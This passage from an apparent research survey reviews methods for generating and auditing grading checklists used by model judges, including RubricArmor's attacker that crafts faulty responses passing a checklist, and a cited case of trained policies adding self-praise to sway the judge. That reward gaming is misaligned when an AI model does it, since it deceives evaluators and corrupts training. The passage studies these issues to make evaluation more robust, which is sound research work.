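**Confirming the fault.** The judge answers all nine items for the email. If any answer were "no", the attacker could use the result to revise its attempt, but this email passes them all. A defect checker, which Yang and colleagues call the quality judge, then reads the instruction, the email and the description of the fault, without seeing the list or the scores. It decides whether the fault is really there and whether it does substantial harm. Let $P_C(y)$ be the pass rate of response $y$ on list $C$, and let $q_t$ be 1 if the defect checker answers "yes" to both questions in round $t$. The attack succeeds if

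$$P_{C_t}(y_t) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad q_t = 1$$

Another model repairs the list by making the smallest change that would catch this fault and similar ones. A poor repair would add "Does the email avoid mentioning a hospital?", which an email with an invented burst pipe would pass. A better one would add "Is the email free of facts that the user did not supply?", which is R8 in other words.

**Accepting the repair.** The judge grades the same email on the revised list $C'$. If the email now fails an item, a reviewer compares the old and new verdicts. It checks that the failure comes from the confirmed fault, that the list still allows other valid responses, and that the sound items have survived. With $b_t = 1$ for the reviewer's approval, RubricArmor keeps the revision if

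$$P_{C'}(y_t) < 1 \quad\text{and}\quad b_t = 1$$

The first condition would be weak alone, because an item such as "Does the email name a plumber?" would also make the hospital email fail. The reviewer therefore has to rule out such items.

The revised list becomes the target of the next attack. The process ends after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row produce no accepted change. The list may still have gaps that the attacker didn't find.

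A later round might recover R9 by attacking with an email that opens with "Here is a draft you could use". It might also miss R9, because the defect checker has to find substantial harm and deleting one line is only a small nuisance.

The attacks can't show that G9, the invented item about thanking the landlord, is wrong, because every successful attack has to pass it. Finding that error would require a search for good responses that fail, which RubricArmor doesn't include. Its reviewer does look for requirements that are too strict, but only when reviewing a repair.

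### Judging results

Yang and colleagues tested the finished lists on nine sets of response pairs from JudgeBench, RewardBench and RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices small differences in content when the style varies. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the lists and filled every other role. A tie earned half a point, so the tie problem described in the section on sample responses matters less here.

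| Method | Average accuracy on nine sets (percent) |
|---|---|
| Direct generation, plain request | 70.11 |
| TICK | 71.00 |
| RRD, equal weights | 72.11 |
| RocketEval | 72.97 |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 73.97 |
| RubricArmor | 77.09 |

RubricArmor did better than the plain request on all nine sets. It gained 12 to 13 points on JudgeBench's knowledge, reasoning and mathematics questions, 8.6 on RM-Bench's mathematics questions, and between 1.7 and 4.1 on the two coding sets, the two chat sets and safety.

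The largest gains are thus on questions with right answers, which suggests that the attacks do more than reveal missing requirements. RubricArmor's items, like RRD's, have to contain everything the judge needs, which can include the answer, and each round gives the model another chance to work out the answer.

The length of the lists fits this explanation. On JudgeBench they grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 items on average, so most of the improvement must come from rewriting items, for instance by adding the answer to a vague one. Yang and colleagues count both missing and vague items as gaps, and vague items seem to have been more common on this benchmark.

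Two reduced versions help show which parts matter. In the first, the attacker only described possible faults, and the repair model worked from those descriptions. The average was 71.69 percent, and accuracy on RewardBench's hard chat pairs fell from 74.7 percent with the unrepaired lists to 69.1. An imagined fault can evidently lead to an item that penalizes good responses. This version is similar to self-revision, which also did little, as described in the section on direct generation.

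In the second version, the attacker wrote a response that passed the list but didn't try to make it bad. The average was 72.80 percent, about the same as RocketEval's. The full method gained 7.0 points over the plain request, more than the two partial gains of 1.6 and 2.7 combined, so it seems to need both an actual response and a deliberate attempt to fail the task.

The extra calls cost money only once per instruction, and most of that cost came in the first three rounds. More than half of the instructions stopped early, after three rounds without a change. If they stopped at round three, their lists never changed, and the whole improvement came from fewer than half of the lists.

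### How much the generator matters

Yang and colleagues repeated the test with five generators and kept GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. Each cell shows accuracy before and after repair.

| Generator | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | RewardBench, hard chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 61.53 → 64.76 | 71.47 → 74.38 | 75.66 → 77.96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62.10 → 73.63 | 78.93 → 83.69 | 74.67 → 78.73 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 67.66 → 76.05 | 80.04 → 85.04 | 75.77 → 78.51 |
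| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 83.47 → 87.50 | 83.35 → 85.92 | 74.34 → 80.48 |
| GLM-5.1 | 85.40 → 86.29 | 82.24 → 85.26 | 72.59 → 77.96 |

On JudgeBench, the choice of generator had a larger effect than the repair. GLM-5.1's first lists were 23 points better than Gemini's first lists and 12 points better than Gemini's repaired lists. Repairing GLM's lists added 0.9 points, which is a few pairs.

A stronger judge didn't make up for a weaker generator. Accuracy was 71.5 percent when GLM-5.1 judged with Gemini's unrepaired lists, but 85.4 percent when GPT-4.1-mini judged with GLM's lists, again probably because GLM's lists more often contained the answer.

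Results on the hard chat pairs suggest that repair will remain useful as generators improve. The five generators' first lists were within about three points of one another on these pairs, GLM-5.1 had the worst, and repair raised its accuracy by 5.4 points. The ability to solve hard problems apparently doesn't enable a model to predict what a user will dislike in a chat response. The weakest generators may not benefit most from repair, because a model has to recognize a fault before it can repair a list. GPT-4.1, for example, started lowest on JudgeBench and gained only 3.2 points.

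Even after fine-tuning, three generators with 8 billion parameters scored lower on average over the nine sets than Gemini with a plain request. Their averages ranged from 63.9 to 68.5 percent, though they were competitive on the hard chat pairs.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) attacked lists but didn't repair them. Its lists award graded points instead of yes/no answers, but they fail in the same way. In each task, the user demands a conclusion that the supplied documents can't support, so an honest response has to say so. One user wants a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents contain no such number. The list Claude Sonnet wrote for this task gave full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0 percent, which treats a lack of trials as proof of no effect. An attacker that answered 0.0 percent scored 100 out of 100, while an honest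 response scored 36.

The researchers counted a list as exploited if a response that broke the task's rules on evidence scored at least as high as the honest one. Over 150 tasks, this happened with 8 percent of Claude Opus 5's lists and 26 percent of GPT-5.4-mini's, with nine other generators in between. Opus 5 also wrote and checked the rule-breaking responses. Stronger models left fewer gaps, but still left some. On 45 of the hardest tasks, a reminder in the prompt to reward faithful use of the evidence cut Opus 5's rate from 36 to 22 percent and Sonnet 5's from 67 to 49 percent. Lists based on a written statement of what the evidence allowed were never exploited on those tasks, so sound lists were possible.

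Whether a list can be exploited also depends partly on chance. Opus 4.8 wrote six lists for each of the 45 tasks, and for 27 tasks the attacker exploited some of the six but not others. A single list from a strong model may lack an item that the same model would include on its next attempt.

### Who confirms the defect

RubricArmor depends on the accuracy of its defect checker. If the checker is too lenient, real gaps in the checklist remain, and if it is too strict, harmless differences become new requirements.

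The choice of model to check for violations can matter a lot. *ImpossibleRubrics* changed only this model and kept 45 lists, the attack responses and the judge's scores fixed. Attackers had exploited 15 of the lists according to Claude Opus 5, 30 according to Gemini 3.8 Flash and 34 according to GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini and GPT confirmed all 15 of Opus's cases, so the disagreement was about how strictly to judge violations. All three models had a written statement of the permitted and forbidden claims for each task. RubricArmor's checker has only the instruction, the response and its own knowledge, so it could well be less consistent.

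The roles in RubricArmor also share one model. If that model gets a derivative wrong, the attacker may submit the correct answer as a fault, the checker may confirm it, and the reviewer may approve an item that penalizes correct responses. Hiding the list from the checker prevents some errors, but not those caused by a shared misunderstanding. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the checker's mistakes can get into the list. Both of their reduced versions drop the checker along with something else, so the checker's own contribution is unknown. Using a checker from another model family would be an easy first test.

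The finished lists were also tested with five other judges. With these, RubricArmor's advantage over the plain request on JudgeBench was between 6.7 and 8.1 points, compared with 11.5 for GPT-4.1-mini, the judge used during repair. Most of the improvement therefore carries over to other judges, but about a third of it may come from wording that suits GPT-4.1-mini in particular.

### Asking from several points of view

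Making the first list broader takes less computation than searching for bad responses that pass. In *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes five short lists for the same instruction, as a user, an expert in the subject, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. In each role, the model also sees a sample response and weights its items from 1 to 3. A program then joins the lists and removes only items with identical wording.

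The prompt for the user role describes someone who pastes AI output straight into their work, which could easily lead to R9 for the landlord email. The expert might add an unwanted item about citing housing law.

The main objection is that five lists have more items than one, so Fu and colleagues also ran a general evaluator five times and joined those lists in the same way. For this test, they used Qwen2.5-3B, their smallest model, as both generator and judge.

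| Lists | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Best single role (educator) | 37.8 | 44.8 |
| General evaluator, once | 40.3 | 40.9 |
| General evaluator, five times | 43.9 | 45.1 |
| Five roles | 51.2 | 55.1 |

Repetition helped a little, and using different roles helped more. It is less clear that the roles produced better items, because ties probably counted as errors here too, and five similar lists will produce more ties than five different ones. With the larger GPT-OSS-120B, the five roles beat a single list by 7.0 points on JudgeBench, but that comparison did not include the repeated version as a control.

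Fu and colleagues also tried having a model merge similar items and remove conflicting ones, but accuracy on JudgeBench fell by 8.0 to 14.6 points. They argue that when several roles produce the same item, it is probably important and should count more than once. That conflicts with the previous section's case for removing duplicates. Shorter lists also tie more often, so this test can't resolve the disagreement.

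One of the researchers' examples shows both the benefit and the risk. A user wanted the investment strategy and history of every company listed on the NASDAQ stock exchange. The single list required the response to cover every company, which no response could do. The five-role list required the response to admit this and to offer a method "instead of exhaustive listing". The response they present as passing the five-role list explains how one might do such an analysis but doesn't discuss any company.

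Su, Gao and colleagues' *Qworld* (2026) also broadens the list before anyone tests it, by expanding each question into different scenarios and perspectives.

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, combine broader drafting with attacks. Their generator writes five lists, and the program keeps the one whose items best separate a stronger model's responses from a weaker model's. It then looks for missing items in four ways:

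- It takes useful items from the four rejected lists.
- It breaks the instruction into single requirements and checks that the list covers each one.
- It writes bad responses that the list might overlook, and a reviewer who can't see the list looks for faults.
- It writes a response meant to pass every item and be good, and a reviewer looks for anything still missing.

The second step is the simplest protection against forgetting something the user said outright. The fourth can find omissions that a deliberately bad response wouldn't reveal. Unlike RubricArmor, Rubricon doesn't require the bad response to fail the revised list. It relies on later pruning, which removes items the weaker model's responses pass clearly more often and items an evasive response could satisfy. Across five benchmarks, Tkachenko and colleagues report 9 percent better agreement with experts' lists than the best rival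 method. That figure is for the whole process, not just the search for missing items.

### Adding items while the policy trains

An attacker has to imagine what a policy might do, but training a policy produces real examples, some of which are hard to foresee. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) cites policies that learned to add self-praise such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which led the judge to accept the advice as relevant.

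*SibylSense* (Xu, Potje and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy on the current lists until its responses satisfy most of the items, then compares those responses with experts' answers to find what the lists still lack. The new items go into a store that guides the generator when it writes its next lists. Unlike RubricArmor's attacker, this policy isn't meant to produce bad responses, so it reveals the gaps that training actually leads to. Each round requires a training run.

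Rezaei and colleagues update the lists at every training step. They pair eight responses from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the responses in each pair and writes weighted items for differences the existing list doesn't cover. After removing duplicates, the program adds about eight items to a human-written list and uses the combined list for that step's reward.

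They motivate this with a bound on how far a missing item can mislead training. Assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of all the items that matter, and let $w_I$ contain the weights of those missing from the list. If $g_U$ is the training step that the true reward would give and $g_R$ the one that the list gives, then

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert_2 \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

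The square root depends only on the policy $\pi_\theta$, so the possible error grows in proportion to the total weight of the missing items. By the same argument, an invented item adds its own weight to the bound. Adding items is therefore safe only if most of them are right.

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with several versions of the lists. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, the model won 46.4 percent of comparisons after training on the human lists alone. With items added from pairs of responses, it won 54.0 or 55.0 percent, depending on which earlier version of the model supplied the second response. Items drawn from single responses gave 48.1 percent. But on held-out prompts with human lists, single responses did about as well as pairs (62.9 compared with 62.7 and 63.2). The single responses also came from the initial policy, so the comparison doesn't separate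 the effect of using pairs from the effect of using fresh responses.

Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, train the generator too. One base model has two small sets of additional weights, one for answering and one for writing lists. At each step it writes several answers and several lists, and a judge scores every answer on every list. An answer's reward is its average score. A list's reward combines four measures with equal weight:

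- how widely its scores for the answers vary
- how different its items are from one another
- how closely it resembles a human-written list for the same prompt
- how much an answer improves, by the human list, when the policy revises it with the generated one

Items score well on the first measure when some answers pass them and others fail, whether or not the items matter. If half of the emails thank the landlord, G9 would score very well. The last two measures are meant to keep the lists tied to what people want.

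Ding and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench's medical prompts. The table gives the share of available points on two medical benchmarks and the all-or-nothing score on FollowBench.

| Reward | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.8 | 45.7 | 38.8 |
| Fixed human lists | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
| EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |
| EvoRubrics without human lists | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |

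The gains over fixed human lists are large, though each experiment ran only once. Adapting the lists explains only part of the gains, because a generator that stayed frozen during training also did better than the human lists, but not as well as the full method.

The version in the last row scores each revised answer on the generated list instead of using the resemblance measure. It kept most of the improvement on HealthBench but left the model below its starting point on the other two benchmarks. Without a human list for comparison, the generator and the policy can converge on a standard that doesn't match anyone else's.

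## Measuring a generated list against a human one

The most direct way to check a generated list is to match its items to those in a reference list that a person wrote for the same instruction. Unmatched reference items are gaps in coverage, and unmatched generated items may be invented. Generated items that match each other are redundant. *SedarEval* (2025), an early example, uses GPT-4 to match generated grading points to reference ones.

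### Three measures

Dhole (2026), in *RubricRAG*, gives a formula for each kind of fault. Let $r_1, \dots, r_m$ be the reference items and $g_1, \dots, g_n$ the generated ones. A function $s$ scores the similarity of two items from 0 to 1, and the threshold $\tau$ sets how similar they must be to match. The share of reference items missed is

$$\mathrm{Missed}@\tau = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_{j}\, s(r_i, g_j) < \tau\right]$$

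The share of generated items that match no reference item, which Dhole calls hallucinations, is

$$\mathrm{Unmatched}@\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_{i}\, s(g_j, r_i) < \tau\right]$$

The share of generated pairs that are too similar is

$$\mathrm{Redundancy}@\tau = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j<k} \mathbf{1}\!\left[s(g_j, g_k) > \tau\right]$$

These values compare the directly generated list for the landlord email (G1 to G9) with R1 to R9 when a person decides which items mean the same thing.

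| Measure | Items concerned | Count | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | R8 (invented facts), R9 (ready to send) | 2 of 9 | 22% |
| Unmatched | G9 (thanks the landlord) | 1 of 9 | 11% |
| Redundant pairs | G6 and G8 (polite, courteous) | 1 of 36 | 2.8% |

G8 isn't unmatched, because it asks for the same thing as R6. It only repeats what G6 already covers.

The last figure understates the redundancy, since politeness makes up two of the nine items and so 22 percent of the pass rate. The measure is small because it divides by the number of pairs, which grows with the square of the list's length. If a list contained all nine reference items twice, only 9 of its 153 pairs, or 5.9 percent, would be redundant, even though half the list would be superfluous. The number of items one could delete without losing a requirement is easier to interpret. It is 1 of 9 for the landlord list and 9 of 18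 for the doubled one.

### What the threshold does

A low threshold lets loosely related items match, so a list appears complete but repetitive. A high threshold has the opposite effect. When Dhole raised the threshold $\tau$ from 0.1 to 0.2 on the same directly generated lists, the share of unmatched items rose from 8.7 to 55.7 percent and redundancy fell from 48.5 to 12.6 percent. A rate of "hallucinated" items therefore means little without the threshold and similarity function used to compute it.

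The choice of similarity function matters because some functions only count shared words. ROUGE-1, a standard example, can be calculated as twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. "Is the email polite?" and "Is the tone of the email courteous?" share three words out of a total of eleven, which gives 0.55. "Is the email polite?" and "Is the email under 150 words?" also share three words, but out of a total of ten, so they score higher, at 0.60, even though they check different things.

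Dhole's thresholds probably apply to word overlap. The average match between directly generated and human lists was about 0.2 when measured by word overlap, but 0.52 when a model rated similarity of meaning. A threshold of 0.2 for similarity of meaning would therefore have been unlikely to leave half the items unmatched.

### RubricRAG on HealthBench

RubricRAG is another method for generating lists. For each new question, it finds similar questions for which people have already written lists and puts up to 20 of those lists in the prompt as examples. Dhole tested it on 300 HealthBench conversations with Qwen3-14B as the generator.

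| Percent | Missed at 0.2 | Unmatched at 0.1 | Unmatched at 0.2 | Redundant pairs at 0.1 | Redundant pairs at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 56.4 | 8.7 | 55.7 | 48.5 | 12.6 |
| RubricRAG | 41.2 | 3.1 | 41.6 | 66.3 | 17.0 |

The examples improved coverage and reduced unmatched items at both thresholds, but they increased redundancy. HealthBench adds points for good behavior and deducts them for bad, and many of the repeats were pairs that scored the same behavior both ways. For example, the generator would write one item rewarding a response for urging a transfer to hospital and another penalizing it for failing to.

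Dhole also scored physician-written responses once with the generated list and once with the human one, and calculated how well the two sets of scores agreed across conversations. The table also includes three other ways of preparing the generator.

| Method | Word overlap | Similarity of meaning | Correlation of scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.43 | −0.04 |
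| Random human lists as examples | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Fine-tuning on human lists | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| RubricRAG | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

With the human lists, the average score was 0.37. RubricRAG did best on both similarity and correlation, but among the other methods, higher similarity did not always come with higher correlation. Reinforcement learning, with a reward based partly on similarity to human lists, produced items that resembled the physicians' more closely than direct generation did, but its scores agreed less with those from the physicians' lists.

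One of the published lists may explain why direct generation scored below zero on average. It was generated for a user in labor at a rural health post without a surgery unit. Five of its items award a total of 17 points. The other five subtract 17, but they describe good behavior, such as "Does not downplay the urgency of complications". Read literally, the list would give an ideal response a score of 0, because the response would meet all ten items. Similarity measures can easily miss this mistake because the words are right and only the sign is wrong. Wording every item so that "yes" is the good answer prevents it.

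### Comparing rankings instead of items

*GenRubric* (2026) has eight models answer each of 700 questions in medicine, finance, law and research, all of which have expert-written lists. Instead of matching items between lists, it ranks the eight responses to each question, once with the generated list and once with the expert list, and measures how far the rankings agree. This makes differences in the lists' wording and length irrelevant.

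Item matching can hide ranking errors, as the landlord email shows. G1 to G9 cover seven of the nine requirements, but the email with the invented hospital stay gets full marks on them if it thanks the landlord, while a truthful email that leaves out the thanks gets only 8/9. The reference list ranks the truthful email higher.

Ranking can miss a gap in the list because it depends on the responses. If none of the eight emails invents a fact, a list without R8 ranks them as well as a list with it. Item matching can find that R8 is missing even when no response violates it.

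### How RubricBench was built

Zhang and colleagues' RubricBench allows both kinds of test. It has a human list for each of its 1,147 pairs of responses, which come from existing collections of human preferences. Chat makes up 37 percent of the pairs, coding and science 24 percent each, instruction following 9 percent and safety 7 percent.

The researchers kept a pair of responses if it was hard in at least one of three ways: the instruction contained several requirements, some of them unstated; the worse response looked better because it was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident; or judge models made two or more reasoning errors when comparing the responses.

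Nine experts produced the lists. For each list, two annotators independently wrote 2 to 10 yes/no items from the instruction alone, covering stated requirements and implied ones, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly visitors. A senior reviewer then merged the two versions, kept what they agreed on and removed subjective or non-essential items. The lists were also checked for contradictions, overlaps and items with no basis in the instruction. Most of the finished lists have four to six items.

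Qwen3-30B-A3B compared each generated item with the human ones to find matches. Two items matched only if they checked the same constraint and would accept or reject essentially the same responses. A general question about quality therefore couldn't match a human item about formatting.

| Method | Items per list | Human items found (%) | Generated items without a match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4 | 54.1 |
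| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3 | 74.1 |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4 | 76.2 |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8 | 68.7 |
| OpenRubrics | 15.4 | 47.5 | 72.6 |

The best method, CheckEval, missed nearly half of what the experts asked for, even though it starts from general criteria that people selected. Longer lists included more of the human items, but most of the added items did not match any human item.

### Unmatched items and invented ones

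The last column overstates how much the generators invented, partly because strict matching penalizes differences in how finely two people divide a task. Suppose the landlord's reference list had a single item, "Does it ask for the heating to be repaired by Friday?" G3 and G4 together cover this item, but each alone accepts responses that it rejects. The measure would count one missed requirement and two hallucinations, although the lists differ only in style.

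The reviewers also removed non-essential items from the human lists, so a sensible generated item may have no match. In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how necessary each item was, from 1 to 5. It gave the lowest rating, for irrelevant or invented items, to 17.9 percent of 732 generated items and 10.1 percent of 574 human ones. Tangential items got a 2, so 17.9 percent is a low estimate of the share of generated items that are useless, though it is still far below 74 percent.

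The matching is also less certain than its agreement rate with experts suggests. Experts labeled 200 generated items and agreed with the model's decision on 79 percent of them. But if around 70 percent of items have no match, a program that always answered "no match" would agree with the experts nearly as often.

These rates don't predict accuracy well either. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, CheckEval found more human items than OpenRubrics' prompt and had fewer unmatched items, but it chose the preferred response in 53.8 percent of pairs, compared with 57.8 percent for OpenRubrics. A single missing item may decide a pair, but recall weights all items equally.

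### What happens when people use the generated lists

The accuracy results don't depend on matching, and they are the stronger evidence that the generated lists were worse. Zhang and colleagues had two experienced annotators choose the better response in each of 100 random pairs, once using the human list and once using a list generated by Gemini. Gemini did the same task with the same lists.

| Evaluator | With the human list (%) | With the generated list (%) |
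|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0 | 61.0 |
| Gemini | 83.0 | 54.0 |

Replacing the human list with the generated one lowered people's scores by 31 points and Gemini's by 29. Replacing the people with Gemini lowered scores by 9 points with the human list and 7 with the generated one. With 100 pairs, each figure could easily be off by several points, but not by 30.

The annotators had to judge by the list they were given, so the 61 percent describes the list and doesn't mean that a bad list confused them about which response was better. A third condition with no list would have shown whether the human lists improved on people's unaided judgment.

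Seven model judges had the same difficulty on the full benchmark. They were right in 46.7 to 60.4 percent of pairs with lists they wrote themselves, and in 73.4 to 85.3 percent with human lists. Every judge scored between 22 and 28 points higher with human lists. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of them, did better with human lists than Gemini 3 Pro did with its own.

This gap should be much smaller on ordinary pairs, where the worse response is plainly worse. Many of the pairs tested here were chosen because the worse response looked attractive or because judge models reasoned badly about them, and a model that overlooks a requirement when judging will often overlook it when writing a list.

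### The requirements that generated lists missed

The gap was much wider for some kinds of request than for others. The table gives results for Gemini 3 Flash using OpenRubrics' format.

| Kind of request | Generated lists (%) | Human lists (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 74.2 | 85.5 |
| Science and mathematics | 65.2 | 84.4 |
| Coding | 59.0 | 88.2 |
| Chat | 54.4 | 82.1 |
| Safety | 25.3 | 91.3 |

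Generated lists came closest to human ones on instruction following, where users spell out what they want. On safety, they led the judge to choose the wrong response most of the time. In one published case, a user asks for explicit content about a real celebrity. The human list requires a short, respectful refusal. The generated list checks for the requested details, so the response that supplies them passes and the refusal fails.

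Another user asked for Java code to convert database queries from SQL to MongoDB "to handle all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human list required the response to admit this and define which queries it would support. The generated list required the code to handle all the cases. It also required a particular software library and a particular design pattern, which the user hadn't asked for. A partial converter that claimed to be complete passed the generated list, while a response that admitted its limits failed.

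The savings question with no interest rate, from the section on direct generation, is another failure of this kind. Rereading the instruction is unlikely to help with any of these failures, because the instruction itself is misleading.

### More computation and more models

As the section on direct generation described, neither sampling more lists nor revising them steadily improved accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also tested how accuracy changed when they used only some of the items in the human lists. With two human items, Gemini 3 Flash was right in 75.4 percent of pairs, and with up to eight it was right in 85.3 percent. GPT-4o-mini went from 64.5 to 72.7 percent. With generated lists, Gemini was right in only about 57 percent of pairs, however many lists were sampled.

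Generating more lists helps only if the new lists include items the earlier ones missed. Chen and colleagues report that GER-Eval, a study of models that write and apply their own criteria, found consistency within a model but not across models. If one model writes similar lists each time, its tenth list will tend to have the same gaps as its first. Agreement between these lists then shows that the model is consistent, but is little evidence that the lists are right.

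Disagreement between models is more useful, because if a second model's list contains a requirement that the first lacks, a person can look at that one item and decide whether it belongs. This won't reveal requirements that both models miss, which may well include the refusals and impossible requests above.

### How far human lists agree

All of these measures treat the human list as correct. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when several people write one. Three graders with business school experience each wrote a list for the same ten answers to case-study questions. They could see the instructor's solution but had not yet seen the model's answer or the generated list.

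The graders' lists averaged 10.7 items, and any two differed in length by 3.6 items on average. Length is a crude comparison, because two lists of ten items might have nothing in common, while a list of seven might cover everything in a list of eleven by combining items. Two graders marking the same answer with their own lists also gave different scores, coming within ten percentage points of each other only 46.7 percent of the time. On one answer, scores ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The automated score came within ten points of a grader's in 40 percent of cases, so it agreed with the graders almost as often as they agreed with one another.

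The graders then saw the generated lists and rated all of them acceptable or mainly acceptable, a much more favorable result than RubricBench's. The generator had the instructor's solution to work from, which must have helped. The test was also looser, because graders could call a list "divergent but valid", while strict matching would count the same divergence as missed and hallucinated items.

RubricBench's lists are probably better than any one person's, since two annotators and a reviewer contributed to each. A natural benchmark for a generator would be the share of one annotator's items that the other also wrote. Zhang and colleagues give agreement rates for the matching step but not for the annotators' first drafts. If two annotators share only 70 percent of their items, a generator that finds 54 percent is much closer to human performance than it seems.

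### When experts preferred the automatic list

In some settings, people prefer a generated list to a human one. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, had five experts compare three lists for each of 25 computer science questions that call for a long, researched answer. People had written the first list for an earlier benchmark, a model wrote the second from its own knowledge, and Claude Opus 4 made the third by pooling and merging points from research reports.

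The experts ranked the lists by coverage of important content, comprehensiveness and usefulness for judging the reports they had just read. Each list was in 50 comparisons. The pooled list won 70 percent, the model's own list 40 percent and the human list 28 percent.

Pooling has an advantage on questions like these because few people can recall everything relevant to a research topic, and several reports together will contain more of it. The experts' criteria also favored the broadest list. They didn't measure whether the pooled list gave more accurate scores, and an expert can like a list that includes items a good answer could leave out. So the result is good evidence about coverage on knowledge-heavy questions. It doesn't contradict RubricBench, where the human advantage was largest on requests that a response shouldn't simply carry out.

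### Preferences as the yardstick

Comparing a list's verdicts with human preferences requires no reference list, but preferences are noisy too. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed on 71.4 percent of pairs, and agreed more often on law than on the arts. The researchers treat this figure as a practical ceiling for a generator trained on the labels, and their own generator reached 65.7 percent.

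The experts were unanimous on 57.8 percent of pairs. If they split 2–1 on the rest, an individual vote matched the majority about 86 percent of the time. A model that predicts majorities could in principle do better than that, so expert agreement isn't a strict ceiling, and some of the remaining error may come from the generator.

An overall preference may also reflect qualities the list was never meant to measure. Hwang and colleagues scored reports on how much of the expected content they covered. These scores agreed with experts' overall preferences in only 25 percent of pairs, but agreement was 58 to 60 percent when the experts rated content coverage itself. Furuhashi and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their harmful items.

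*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) raises a harder objection, because people in that study did worse with criteria written by experts than with no criteria. For each of 30 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 produced legal work at three levels of quality, following instructions to be excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as depth, precision and nuance. Some of the 51 lawyers scored the three outputs using criteria that legal experts had written for that task, while others compared the outputs two at a time without criteria.

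| Measure | Direct comparison | Expert criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Share of pairs in the intended order | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Median minutes per evaluation | 1.9 | 4.7 |

The first row makes the difference look larger than it is for any single judgment. It combines many lawyers' judgments before ranking three outputs, so a modest but consistent tendency can produce a nearly perfect order. For individual pairs, the lawyers matched the intended order 67 percent of the time when comparing the outputs and 54 percent when using the criteria.

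Length explains part of the advantage. Better outputs tended to be longer. When the researchers reversed this pattern in 300 further comparisons, they estimated that about 66 percent of the lawyers' preference above chance was associated with length. Without that part, the share of pairs in the intended order would be about 0.56, barely ahead of the criteria. Yang and colleagues note that length may be part of quality in legal work, where a better memo often covers more exceptions, so removing its entire effect probably goes too far.

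The criteria were also poorly suited to detecting the differences. On about three-quarters of item-by-item comparisons, outputs from different levels got the same mark. A yes/no item can record that a memo discusses a clause but not how well, and the three levels differed mainly in how well they did this. On RubricBench, where the worse response often fails some requirement outright, people with human lists picked the better response 92 percent of the time. They also compared two responses directly instead of scoring each one alone. Human lists seem to be a good standard for judging whether a response meets its requirements but a poor one for ranking responses that all meet them.

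In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) use a different kind of human evidence, the comments that reviewers leave on drafts. They infer criteria from past comments and test whether a model given those criteria can predict the comments on new drafts. Across nine tasks, the predictions scored an average of 2.9 out of 10 without the criteria and 4.9 with them. The criteria apply to a type of document rather than a single request, but the same idea could help with reference lists, because people who can't state a requirement in advance often notice at once when a draft breaks it.

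### Auditing a sample of lists

Anyone with thousands of generated lists can check only some of them by hand. The following procedure combines the safeguards from these studies.

1. **Draw two samples.** Take about 50 instructions at random. Add a separate group in which a good response should refuse, ask for information or say that the task is impossible, and report its results separately. These requests may be too rare to show up in the random sample.
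2. **Write the reference lists blind.** Have two people write a list for each instruction before they see the generated one, as Patel and colleagues' graders did. Merge the two versions but keep the originals.
3. **Match by meaning.** Count two items as a match if the same responses would pass both. Let several generated items together match one reference item, and check that "yes" is the good answer to each.
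4. **Sort the unmatched items.** Decide whether each is a requirement that both people forgot, an optional merit or an invention. Add the forgotten requirements to the reference list.
5. **Calculate the rates.** Report the share of requirements missed, the share of items invented and the share one could delete as repeats. Then compare the two people's original lists with each other in the same way, to see how much disagreement is normal.
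6. **Score some responses.** Apply both lists to several responses of varying quality and compare the rankings. Where they differ, have someone compare the responses directly and find the item responsible.
7. **Fix the prompt and draw a new sample.** Testing the new prompt on the old instructions would make it look better than it is.

A program can first run simple checks on every list. For example, Li and colleagues want a RubricHub list to have between 3 and 25 items, and the program can flag any list outside that range without anyone reading it.

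Fifty lists are enough to find common faults but not rare ones. If none of the 50 has a particular fault, up to about 6 percent of the whole collection could still have it, at the 95 percent confidence level. In a collection of 130,000 lists, that would be about 7,500.

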